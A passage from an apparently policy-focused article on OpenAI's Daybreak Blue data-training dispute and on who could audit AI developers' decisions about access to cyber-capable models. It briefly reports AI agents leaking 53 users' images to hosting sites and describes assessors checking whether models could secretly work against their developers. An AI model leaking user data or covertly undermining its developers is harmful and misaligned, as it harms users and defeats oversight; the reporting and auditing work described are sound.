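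The objection became a public dispute on 30 October, when OpenAI emailed members of Daybreak Blue to say that from 29 November it would use their sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, including the safeguards against cyber misuse. According to the sentence quoted in *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen* (Cornelißen, 2026), OpenAI would do this even if the user had turned off the setting that allows training. Until then, OpenAI had excluded these sessions from training. Individuals had to switch on stronger account security to join Daybreak, which automatically turned the training setting off.

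Business and enterprise accounts were exempt, so an independent researcher would have had less protection than a company doing the same work. The email also said that individuals would lose Blue's permissions on OpenAI's developer interface from 20 November unless they moved to a business account, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026). They could still use Blue through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

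Researchers complained that unreported bugs and their own techniques would become training data, and some worried that OpenAI would use their work to compete with them. Within hours, OpenAI promised a separate way to opt out, according to AI Founders' *OpenAI's Daybreak Blue U-Turn Shows the Toggle Was Never Your Contract* (2026). OpenAI could still use sessions for safety purposes if a safety check flagged them.

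Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, replied to Johnson for the company in early November. He said users could still opt out of training. He also said the message was meant to explain that OpenAI may use data from high-risk activity to prevent abuse of its models, and that it would not train on defenders' work.

The policy Matin describes is reasonable, but the email described a broader one. It listed safeguards as one part of improving the models, so a user who read it literally would have expected ordinary training on their sessions. Infobae also points out that OpenAI had not said, for example, how long it would keep the sessions, whether people would read them, or whether it would filter out unpatched flaws. These details matter to a researcher with a confidentiality agreement, whether or not the sessions are used for training.

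Training a model on this material carries a risk that storing it for review does not, because the model may reproduce it and the training data itself can leak. Scripps News' *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* reports that OpenAI's agents had access to users' images because the company trains on anonymised user data, and that the agents posted 53 of the images to image-hosting sites as unlisted links. Anonymising a photograph may protect the person who uploaded it, but removing a client's name from an exploit does little good if the exploit still works.

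Providers can monitor use without training models on customers' sessions. Anthropic promised in June not to train new Claude models on the data it retains under its 30-day rule, or to use that data for anything unrelated to safety. Customers cannot verify this themselves, but an auditor could trace a sample of retained sessions to see which systems received them. OpenAI could make the same promise for all Daybreak sessions and lose little, since it can test its safeguards on attacks written by its own staff or paid testers.

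### Who could carry out an audit

Several bodies already examine AI developers or may soon do so, but few of them look at who gets access.

| Possible auditor | What it examines | Does it reach access decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI and the UK's AISI | Models and their safeguards | Not in their published work |
| Outside assessors under the White House accord | At OpenAI, training, alignment tests and monitoring | Not in the first agreements |
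| Private auditors under Illinois SB 315 | Developers' safety practices | Only if the commitments they check cover access |
| Auditors covered by California AB 1405 | Depends on the audit, since the measure concerns the auditors | Not by itself |
| The independent body Anthropic has suggested | Undecided | It could, if its founders gave it that task |

CAISI and AISI have shown technical skill in testing several models, and could probably establish whether a Daybreak Red account permits what OpenAI says it permits. To judge whether OpenAI was right to refuse a particular hospital or researcher, they would need records that a model test does not produce. If CAISI audited decisions about who gets access, it might also have to assess those made by its own department, Commerce, such as the June list for Mythos 5.

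On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors and said this was part of meeting its commitments under the voluntary White House accord. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which the model learns from rewards. Transluce will assess how good OpenAI's alignment tests are, and Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training.

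This is useful work, and the part on monitoring overlaps with what an audit of Daybreak would need. But Mowshowitz observes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the kind of checking an audit of admissions or removals would involve. He also considers the access far short of what Sam Altman pledged in September, when Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to give embedded evaluators the same access as an employee. The assessors can speak only to certain staff and cannot read the company's internal chat. Three former safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired agree that the company has retreated from the pledge. Their firing may colour their view, but they know from experience what employees can see.

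Apollo's terms for publication would suit an audit of an access programme. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. An auditor of Glasswing or Daybreak would need the same freedom, since almost everything in the records is confidential. The terms are weaker on conversations with employees, because Apollo cannot publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In an audit of admissions, this restriction could exclude what might be the most revealing evidence, such as an employee's account of why a competitor's application went unanswered.

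The state measures could make auditing less dependent on developers' goodwill. Illinois SB 315 provides for private auditors of frontier developers. What these auditors can assess about access depends on the standard they use. If it is the developer's own safety framework, they can check whether a model rated "Critical" went only to users who met the promised security requirements, but they would have no basis for criticising an unfair refusal unless the framework made some promise to applicants. California AB 1405 began in 2025 as a proposal to register AI auditors with the state and set rules for their conduct. This would help customers and officials decide which auditors to trust, but it would not by itself oblige a developer to open its records of access decisions.

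When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it wrote that an independent body of private and public organisations might, in the medium term, be the ideal home for large-scale cybersecurity projects of this kind. It did not mention audits. If the body took over Glasswing, it would choose the project's members and would need its own auditor. If it only audited, it could examine and compare refusals and removals at several developers, which no company can do alone. In that case, its staff should not come from companies that hold or want access.

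Anthropic or OpenAI could hire an existing audit firm now, without waiting for such a body. The company would give the firm a year of applications and removals, along with a monthly sample of sessions, and let it publish the results on terms like Apollo's. The firm would need security specialists to judge the sessions, but reviewing the applications is much closer to ordinary audit work.
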